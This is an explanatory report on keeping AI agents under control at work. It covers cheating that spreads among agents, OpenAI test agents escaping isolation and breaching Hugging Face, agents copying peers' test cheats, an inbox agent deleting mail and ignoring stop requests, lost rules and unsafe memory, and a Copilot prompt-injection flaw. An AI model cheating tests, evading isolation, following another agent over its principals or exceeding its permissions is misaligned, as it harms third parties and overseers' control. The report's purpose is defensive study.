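An accepted cheat might encourage other agents to cheat because it shows them how or because it suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted", so apparent permission matters. Even with no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a single sentence told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which suggests that seeing how to cheat matters too. Agents in an invoice system could be tempted in the same way if the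 system accepted every payment that matched a purchase order and one agent began editing purchase orders to fit.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents gave no warnings, 30% of agents were cheating within a few rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These figures come from one programming problem, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

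Whether an agent copies cheating also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Deployers therefore cannot assume that every model from one developer will resist copying cheats.

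Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no agent could pass the tests honestly. Companies sometimes give agents impossible tasks by accident, but the 94% figure does not predict how often agents would cheat in ordinary work.

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a gap in the automatic grader. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones. After 37 genuine solutions, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the spread.

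### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

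About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped Hugging Face's systems held clues to how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

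Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems when OpenAI contacted it.

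Wijk and colleagues found that the agents understood the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly took part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission, although the second had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

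OpenAI's training may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training agents to work in teams. Redwood Research suggests that such training may teach models to comply with other agents and copy them, even when those agents misbehave. The agents that joined may also have been easier to recruit than most because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

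**Which safeguards failed.** The agents escaped their isolation through previously unknown flaws in a software service they shared. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on this test. It later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand their significance. Staff rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. Within days, the agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

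**Resemblance to ordinary use.** Most companies do not ask agents to attack software, launch tens of thousands at once or let them run for days. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI (2026) never intended to release and has since deactivated. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber security safeguards off. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is reassuring, but a single agent started the July message board, and even a rare behaviour is likely to appear among tens of thousands of agents.

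Other features of the incident could easily occur in an ordinary company. Agents get impossible tasks, share services that nobody thought of as communication channels, and leave warning signs that never reach the person who could act on them. A dependency graph like Narayanan and Nagaraj's would have missed the message board, because nobody had declared it.

The outside investigation was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, relied on data the company supplied, and did not examine its safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

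### Measures against the spread

**Structured messages.** A deployer can make agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. The invoice reader might pass on only an invoice number, an amount and a currency. Ordinary software could then reject a message with no currency, and the fields would leave little room for an instruction hidden in the invoice. A wrong amount in the right format would still get through. None of these experiments tested message formats separately. In the closest evidence, Kim and colleagues found that groups whose agents checked each other's work, or had a coordinator check it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. The reduction was 31.4% in financial analysis, where they think structured numerical answers made checking easier.

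**Limited shared memory.** Vaid gave some agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task therefore removed most of the effect, but the new agent also lacks any useful context missing from the notes.

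**Separate checkers.** Kim and colleagues measured an average improvement far smaller than the 80% in the opening example. If a checker reduced errors at each of the 20 steps by 22.7%, the chance of success would rise from 54% to only about 63%. Checking would also add turns, since centralised groups took nearly four times as many as a single agent.

Vaid's AI reviewer did much better, approving only one of 172 cheats, even though it used the same model as the agents it was checking. Sharing a model is therefore not always a serious weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when Wijk and colleagues used it to analyse records of the Hugging Face attack, often uncritically adopting the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The tasks may explain the difference. Vaid's reviewer compared short pieces of code with a clear rule, while the investigators' agents had to interpret records that were often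 millions of words or word fragments long.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading, however. In Vaid's experiment, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed work cheated, although the reviewer had rejected the cheat in nearly every case. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, but Vaid has not tested this. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

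**Warnings and corrections.** Vaid tested several ways to slow the spread once agents could see a cheat.

| Measure | Agents cheating without it | Agents cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest agent, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
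| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Warnings work better if they come before the system has accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. The warning also had to appear in the team's chat, as a similar note in the record, above the honest agent's own code, made almost no difference.

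**Fewer connections.** Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to each other, compared with 34% where links were random, but the experiment was too small to show that the layout caused the difference. Blocking everything downstream of a failure, as Narayanan and Nagaraj propose, should contain errors more effectively if the map of dependencies is complete. None of the studies described here measured its effect on working agents.

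Vaid suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance, which the objectors in Google DeepMind's experiment lacked. That power would need limits, because a mistaken or hijacked agent could use it to reject good work.

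## How an agent's behaviour changes after approval, and when to approve it again

Safeguards against cascades assume that each agent still behaves roughly as it did when the company approved it. But agents can change without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose a customer-support agent can refund orders. In January the company checks 100 of its refunds and finds that two went to customers not entitled to them. In June it checks another 100 and finds four. The company needs to know whether the agent has changed and, if so, why, because different causes need different repairs.

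### Drift, chance and old faults

The extra wrongful refunds may be chance. An agent whose true error rate had stayed at 2% would make four or more mistakes in 100 cases about 14% of the time. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can treat two identical requests differently, and small differences can grow over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. If an agent collapses in one run out of ten in both January and June, it has not drifted, but a company that saw one good run in January and one bad run in June might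 think it had.

The agent may also have had the fault since its release. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent sort a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. She had told it to suggest what to delete but to do nothing until she agreed. In her account, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, the real inbox was so large that the software compressed the agent's history to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting her mail and ignored several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it. The fault was there from the start of the trial, but the test inbox was too small to reveal it.

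To tell these explanations apart, the company can run the same stored cases many times on the January version of the agent and on the current one. If both versions make the same mistakes equally often, the fault was already there in January. If the current version makes more mistakes than the January version, and the difference is too large to be chance, the agent has drifted. The company can make this comparison only if it kept the January instructions, memory, tools and settings, and if the provider still offers the January model.

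### Changes by the provider

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model does not control when that model changes. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) calls the result "dependency drift". Developers adjust an agent's instructions to suit a particular model, and the same instructions may produce different behaviour from its successor. The provider can also change safety rules or settings around the model without replacing it.

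In March 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code began complaining that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying models.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce long delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
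| A feature to clear old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity, which a bug made repeat on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The agent lost track of why it was doing things and became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep its messages short | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one test fell by 3% |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder for staff to notice, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers saw its effect only when they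 used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the agent's instructions one by one.

Companies that built their own agents directly on Anthropic's models were not affected. But a company that used Claude Code and checked only the model's version number would not have noticed the first two changes. Many customers would also have had less information and fewer engineers to find the cause than Anthropic, which makes both the model and the agent.

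### Instructions that fade or disappear

An agent's instructions can also lose their influence during a single long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) ran the early experiments on this problem, which they call goal drift, and reported them in *Technical Report*. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a written goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and received emails and news articles that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit.

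The drift score compared each agent with a baseline run without this pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline run but only 60% under pressure, it scored 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 simulated trading quarters. They scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift considerably.

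In a harder version, agents had instructions to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the distance between the instructions and the decision was not the main cause. The agents seem instead to have continued the pattern of their own earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, a refund agent that has approved 50 easy claims in one session may be too ready to approve the next.

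An agent can also lose an instruction entirely. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it regularly replaces older parts of the history with a summary, which can omit the instruction. This happened in Yue's inbox. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested for this problem with seven models from different developers. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule.

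No agent broke a rule that it could still see. After an agent's history was compressed once into a summary, agents broke the rules in 30% of cases, and the two worst models did so in 59%. In a sample of 81 compressed histories, agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 40% of those it left out.

After compression, violations of rules that a company had written for itself rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not deleting a live database. Models learn the general norms in training and often follow them without a reminder, but they can get a company's spending limit only from the text. Tests that cover only general norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

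Chen proposes keeping the rules out of the compression and copying them back word for word afterwards. This eliminated violations for about 47 extra tokens per compression, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions in a separate test. Putting the rules in the system message, which the software did not compress, worked equally well. Chen made the summaries deliberately short, so longer ones would probably lose fewer rules. But an agent that runs for days compresses its history repeatedly, and violations reached 78% after four rounds.

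Keeping a rule in view prevents only some of an agent's mistakes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that still has its goal but has lost track of what that goal refers to. For example, a refund agent might stop requiring customers to return goods, or it might still require returns but check the wrong order. Restating the rule would fix only the first mistake, and a single drift score would not show which had occurred.

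### Memory that accumulates

Some agents save notes on completed tasks and consult them during similar ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains how this can change an agent's behaviour without any attacker. The agent stores the runs that earned good feedback and later applies the same approach to cases where it does not fit. For example, a refund agent might save many conversations in which a quick refund earned five stars. The notes would be accurate, but they would steer the agent towards giving refunds.

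*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect even when every note came from a harmless task. The researchers let agents build up notes from ordinary work on websites, then asked them to do harmful things in a browser. The models themselves did not change. As a control, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

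| Model | Harmful requests carried out without notes | With notes | With extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| **Claude 4.5 Sonnet** | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out longer text as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to the content of the notes on completed tasks, which describe how to get things done but contain no examples of when to refuse. Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe. In a household simulation, the researchers repeated the safety test after every 20 steps. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

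Adding notes about refusals made agents safer, but also made them refuse some harmless requests. A company could also delete the notes regularly, but the agent would then lose what it had learned. Old notes can be wrong as well as one-sided. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests for that problem by giving agents a mixture of correct and misleading memories in seven fields, including medicine.

### Agents that write their own instructions

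An agent can also turn its experience into skills of its own, like those OpenClaw's users write and share. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard method. Many tasks later, somebody asks the agent to set up the standard scripts on a new computer. The agent follows its saved skill and sends out that computer's private settings, although nobody asked it to.

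This kind of harm occurs only if the agent saves an unsafe procedure, retrieves it for a later task and then follows it. To observe each step, Mao and colleagues gave agents sequences of 21 tasks and erased everything except the saved skills after each one. Malicious and harmless tasks alternated in blocks of three, and every sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, using four agents that included Claude Code and OpenClaw.

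All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning also made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a company that measured only performance might have approved of the change. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious. All four agents also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

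Mao and colleagues then added a check when the agent saves a skill and another when it retrieves one. In tests with OpenClaw, the checks reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%, but they also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A second version, which first tests whether a repaired skill still works, kept more of the agent's usefulness and reduced harm by 16 percentage points. A company that approves such an agent only once does so before most of its skills exist. These checks in effect approve each new skill separately.

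### New tools, data and users

An agent can also behave differently because its surroundings have changed. An agent given a new tool may use it for a task that the old method handled more safely. If the shop's order system starts recording partial deliveries as complete, the refund agent may reject valid claims while still following its instructions. Customers may also learn which stories get a refund and share them online.

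The experiments on goal drift, compression and memory do not isolate these changes, so they provide little evidence of how often the changes cause trouble. In principle, these changes are easier to trace than a gradual build-up of notes, because somebody usually knows when the company connected a tool or opened the agent to new customers. This helps only if that person tells whoever is responsible for the agent.

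### Whether newer models drift less

Newer models are much better at keeping to a goal they can see. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps under pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then handed its history to another model for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Deployers should therefore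 not expect to fix a drifting agent by replacing its model mid-task, and would do better to start the new model with a clean history.

Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, most of the newer models returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. That goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the researchers counted prioritising sicker patients instead as drift. Drift scores like these measure obedience to the assigned goal, which is not always the same as good behaviour.

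Better models help less with lost instructions and one-sided memory. In the main test of Chen's experiment, GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compressing its own history, but in a further test it broke 53% of them when working from a summary that DeepSeek's model had written. Much of its apparent reliability therefore came from writing good summaries. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the safest model in Zhao and colleagues' browser tests, but it also became less safe once it had notes. The models in Menon and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may recover better from inherited drift, but even a perfectly obedient model cannot follow a company rule that the software has deleted.

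### Measuring a change

To detect drift, a company needs a baseline, a record of what the agent did on a known set of tasks when the company approved it. The company can then compare this record with the agent's later actions on similar tasks. Suppose the refund agent originally approved 70% of claims, refused 20% and passed 10% to a person, and now approves 78%, refuses 20% and passes on 2%. A statistical test can detect this fall in referrals in about 60 cases, without anyone having to judge whether any refund was correct. But the comparison does not show whether the change is bad, because the agent may have become better at handling difficult claims.

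Wrongful refunds matter more and take longer to count. Let p₀ be the approved rate of 2% and p₁ the higher rate of 4% that the company wants to detect. The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The approximate number of cases it must check is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With these rates, the part inside the square brackets is 0.395 ÷ 0.02, or 19.75, and its square is about 390. In 390 cases, the company would expect about 8 wrongful refunds at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so it could raise the alarm at 13 wrongful refunds.

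If the agent makes 500 refunds a day and staff can check 20 of them, 390 checks take about four working weeks. By then the agent will have made roughly 200 more wrongful refunds than it would have at the old rate. The figure of 390 assumes that the company knows the original 2% rate exactly. If the company estimated that rate from a sample, it needs about 900 cases from each period. Testing more often also makes false alarms more likely. A company that runs a fresh test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the agent never changes.

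**Rare failures.** Suppose the agent sometimes sends one customer's bank details to another, and the rate doubles from one case in 10,000 to two. The company still needs enough cases to expect about 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one, which means about 80,000 cases. At 20 checks a day, that would take about 16 years. Automatic checks on every case could shorten this if software can recognise the failure. Otherwise the company cannot rely on detecting the increase statistically in time, and has to limit what the agent can do, for example by denying it access to bank details.

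An agent's rate of wrong refunds can also rise from 2% to 4% when the agent has not changed but the mix of claims has. Suppose it wrongly refunds 1% of simple claims and 6% of complicated ones. If the share of complicated claims grows from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 2% to 4%.

| | Simple claims | Complicated claims | Overall rate of wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 80% of cases, 1% wrongful | 20% of cases, 6% wrongful | 2% |
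| **June** | 40% of cases, 1% wrongful | 60% of cases, 6% wrongful | 4% |

The company can avoid this mistake by comparing error rates separately for simple and complicated claims. A changing mix can also hide drift. If all claims became simple and the error rate on simple claims doubled to 2%, the overall rate would stay at 2%. Whether the errors come from drift or a changed mix affects the remedy more than the urgency, because the company loses the money either way. An agent that has not drifted may still need a new approval if most of its work is now the kind it does badly.

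Comparing an agent with its baseline can produce false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, because an agent might reach the same decisions for worse reasons. For the riskiest agents, their method collects at least 500 examples of reasoning before approval and measures how far later examples differ from them. In their simulation, they tested a common way of setting the alarm, which is to compare two halves of the baseline with each other. It flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents even though they were behaving normally, because of a mismatch in sample sizes. Setting the alarm with samples drawn in the same way as the later ones removed the problem.

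### What testing before release can establish

Tests before release provide a baseline for later comparison and can reveal faults the agent already has. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows procedures, asks for approval when it should, uses the right tools in the right order, and copes with errors. Testers should examine the whole sequence of steps as well as the result, and repeat each test, sometimes with small variations.

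In the sandbox run by Google and Singapore's government, agents were tested on realistic tasks. Besides helping with social assistance, they checked the quality of government websites and tested the safety of chatbots. For the chatbot work, the testers collected trick questions that people had really used, in various lengths, languages and formats. The agent coped well with different languages and formats but had trouble copying long answers accurately, because it read them from screenshots. A test with short invented answers might have missed this fault. The testers used real chatbots, some of them in a protected copy of the live system, so they could also see how the agent dealt with slow pages and usage limits.

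Success in such tests is weaker evidence than failure. Rare errors may not appear during a test, just as they may not appear among the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot, and a clean record applies only to the conditions tested. Yue's trial lasted for weeks, but she might have learned more from a single day with a full-sized copy of her inbox.

Testers can reproduce some of the conditions an agent will meet later. They can fill its memory with months of notes, compress its history several times and check whether it still follows the company's rules. Menon and colleagues recommend long simulations before release for a similar reason. These tests cannot show how an agent will behave after an update the provider has not yet written.

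### Singapore's triggers for a review

IMDA therefore advises deployers to decide in advance which events will start a review. It names four kinds of trigger, which are better at covering some causes of drift than others.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Model updates, changes to tools | Changes by the provider, if it announces them; new tools |
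| **Environmental** | A new field of use, changes in the business | New kinds of users, data or tasks |
| **Performance** | Unusual behaviour, worse results | Lost instructions, one-sided memory and unsafe skills, once they have visible effects |
| **Regulatory** | New compliance requirements | An unchanged agent that no longer meets the rules |

Gradual changes in memory or skills set off only the performance trigger, which depends on measurement and so may come weeks late. A deployer could reduce this delay by treating a set number of new notes or skills as a technical trigger.

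IMDA also grades changes by risk. Minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, may need only a light review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require the deployer to reassess the risks immediately. EU law has a comparable test for "substantial modification".

The grading saves effort, but the Claude Code case shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. An instruction to write shorter messages looks like a refinement and would probably have received a light review, yet it made the agent worse at programming. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's main instructions, separately for each model. If a change might make the agent less capable, the company also releases it gradually and monitors it for a time. Other deployers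 could run the same automatic tests after every change and use IMDA's grades to decide how much human review to add.

### Controls that make re-approval easier

Hydari and colleagues describe three groups of controls. In the first, the company runs a stored set of important and unusual cases before each change goes live. Software compares the new version's steps with the old version's, and the change goes ahead only if the scores stay within set limits. For the refund agent, the set might include a customer who claims twice for the same parcel and another who asks for a refund to a different bank card.

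The second group makes changes visible and limits their effects. A register lists every agent, tool and set of instructions with its version number. A *model gateway*, a layer of software between the company's agents and the models they use, lets the company switch models without rewriting each agent, though it would still have to test each agent with the new model.

The third links an agent's autonomy to the evidence. Hydari and colleagues classify actions as green, yellow or red. An agent may perform green actions, such as sorting support tickets, on its own, and yellow ones, such as scheduling payments to known suppliers, within fixed limits. Red ones, such as writing to a live database, need a person's authorisation. If the warning signs pass a threshold, the system automatically reduces the agent's autonomy until the company has retested the agent. The refund agent would still prepare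 refunds, but a person would have to approve them.

A system's design also affects how much must be re-approved. Hydari and colleagues describe an insurer, observed by one of them, that ran separate agents for car, home and life policies one after another, so a change to one could mean retesting the whole chain. They suggest running such agents in parallel. They report no test of whether their controls reduce drift or its costs, so the case for these controls rests on reasoning and experience.

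### Whether constant re-approval is workable

Anthropic made three significant changes to Claude Code in about six weeks. A customer with several such agents, each with its own tools, instructions and growing memory, could spend all its time approving them again. If a person needs three minutes to judge a refund, the 390 checks take almost 20 hours. A company might accept that a few times a year but not after every edit. Frequent requests could also make reviewers careless.

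Hydari and colleagues treat repeated testing as part of a "stochastic tax", the continuing expense of keeping an unpredictable system within acceptable limits, and suggest calculating it per completed transaction. If a review costs €1,000 and the agent makes 10,000 refunds before the next review, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each refund. If the agent makes only 200, the review adds €5 to each, and the company may be better off without the agent.

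Automation can reduce the work of re-approval. Narayanan and Nagaraj also argue that periodic human reviews are too slow for agents. In their design, software regularly asks the provider which version of the model is running. If the version changes, the system can immediately change the agent's status, and an agent without a valid status cannot run. This detects only changes that the provider reports as a new version, so it would have missed a change in Claude Code's default settings. Automatic decisions also make false alarms more disruptive, since a badly set alarm could stop most of a bank's important agents on an ordinary day. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore do not let a single warning trigger an irreversible action. Hydari and colleagues' temporary cut in autonomy is also milder than a complete stop.

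A company can also reduce what it needs to approve. If the payment system refuses any refund above €100, that limit holds even if the agent's model, memory or instructions change, and a review can concentrate on smaller refunds. Memory is still difficult to review because it may change with every task, so there is no obvious time to do it. The company can freeze the memory between reviews, so that the agent can use old notes but not add new ones. Frozen notes can still make an agent less safe, as they did in some of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but the company can test the agent with the exact notes it will use.

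## Enforcing limits and detecting failures while an agent runs

A refund limit in the payment system is a *runtime control*, a check that operates while the agent is acting and can block, pause or escalate an action. Runtime controls work well for enforcing written rules. Companies also want them to catch unforeseen failures, which is harder and costs more.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay €4,200 to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. With a runtime control in place, the payment goes through five steps:

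1. The model writes a structured request to the payment tool, giving the supplier, the amount and the account number.
2. Software between the agent and the tool intercepts the request and holds it.
3. A separate component compares the request with the company's policy and with the history of earlier actions. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is below the €5,000 limit. But this account has never received a payment, and the policy requires a person to confirm the first one.
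4. The component allows the action, blocks it or escalates it. Here it escalates, so the payment waits for the clerk.
5. The component records the request, the rule that applied, the outcome and the clerk's answer.

A sentence hidden in the invoice could lead the model to request the payment but could not change the rule, because the model takes no part in the decision.

This protection works only if the clerk's approval covers the exact request. If the agent can change the account number afterwards, her check is worthless. The company must also decide what happens when the checking component breaks down. Blocking every payment is safer, but then a fault in one program stops the accounts department from paying anyone.

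The check also has to cover every route out of the system. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, says in *The AI Intervention Layer* that a company may need to enforce its policy when the agent retrieves data, calls a tool, assembles a response or sends something out. It adds that some checks must finish before the agent continues, because the risk is immediate, while others can run in parallel.

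### Limits in software and instructions in a prompt

The company could instead write "never pay a new account without confirmation" in the agent's instructions. This takes a minute, and the model will usually obey. But it may misread the sentence, follow a planted instruction instead, or lose the rule when the software compresses the agent's history. Joshi and colleagues point to A2AS, a security framework for agents that puts many of its rules in the text the model reads. Its developers acknowledge what they call "security reasoning drift", in which variations in the model's reasoning lead it to misinterpret a rule or follow only part of it.

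IMDA therefore advises deployers to consider deterministic safeguards, especially for higher-risk actions. These safeguards apply predefined logic and give the same answer to the same request every time. The deployer can block a tool or make it read-only instead of telling the agent not to use it, and can build the order of steps in a required procedure into the software. IMDA adds that system-level rules are the same for every user, while instructions tend to vary between users. It suggests placing some of these controls in the Model Context Protocol connection, since much of the traffic between an agent and the company's systems passes through it.

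Fixed rules cannot cover some risks. For example, a list of forbidden words would not stop every insulting email to a supplier, because there are too many ways to be insulting. IMDA accepts that a safeguard based on another model can work best in such cases.

Two companies in its framework combine both approaches. After Cyber Sierra's agent drafts an answer to a compliance questionnaire, a language model judges whether the answer fits the question and the evidence, and a program scores its faithfulness to the sources. If the answer does not pass both tests within three rounds, the system stops the agent. Ant International, a payments company, builds similar checks into the agent workflows its employees design. One check tries to reconstruct the original task from the answer, and another sends the question to other models. The workflow ends after a set number of failures.

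The limit on attempts is important because each attempt is another chance for a bad answer to pass. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad answers, and the agent produces only bad answers. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the agent has a 27% chance of getting at least one accepted in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten.

### Rules about sequences

To do its job, a customer-support agent needs to read customer records and send email. A system that judges each action separately has to allow both, so it would also let the agent read 1,000 records and email them to a stranger.

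The remedy is to let the decision depend on history. If *a* is the proposed action and *h* is what the agent has done so far, a rule for single actions calculates D(*a*), while a rule for sequences calculates D(*a*, *h*). For the support agent:

- D(read a record, any history) = allow
- D(send an outside email, no record read) = allow
- D(send an outside email, record read earlier) = escalate

The software can set a marker when the agent opens a customer record and check for it when the agent tries to send an email, so it does not have to search the whole history each time.

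Attackers can exploit combinations of actions that are each normal for an agent. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email instructions that made the agent send out the user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. Reading email, opening files and sending information are all normal work for such an assistant. A rule about sequences of actions could stop it from sending private files anywhere once it has read a message from a stranger.

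The simple version of the rule blocks too much, since a support agent's job is to write to customers about their own records. A better version lets the agent write only to the customer whose record it has just opened. The company could also track which data went into each message, but a model can paraphrase private information without copying a single field from the record, as in "Your neighbour is behind on her payments." To be safe, the system would have to treat everything the model writes as possibly affected by everything it has already read, so restrictions on the agent would build up over the day. Starting a new session for each customer prevents this, provided the agent carries no memory between sessions.

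Two agents can also split the sequence between them, intentionally or not. The first reads the records and passes on a summary, and the second emails the summary without ever having opened a record. The marker therefore has to stay attached to the data, including when the data passes through shared files and long-term memory.

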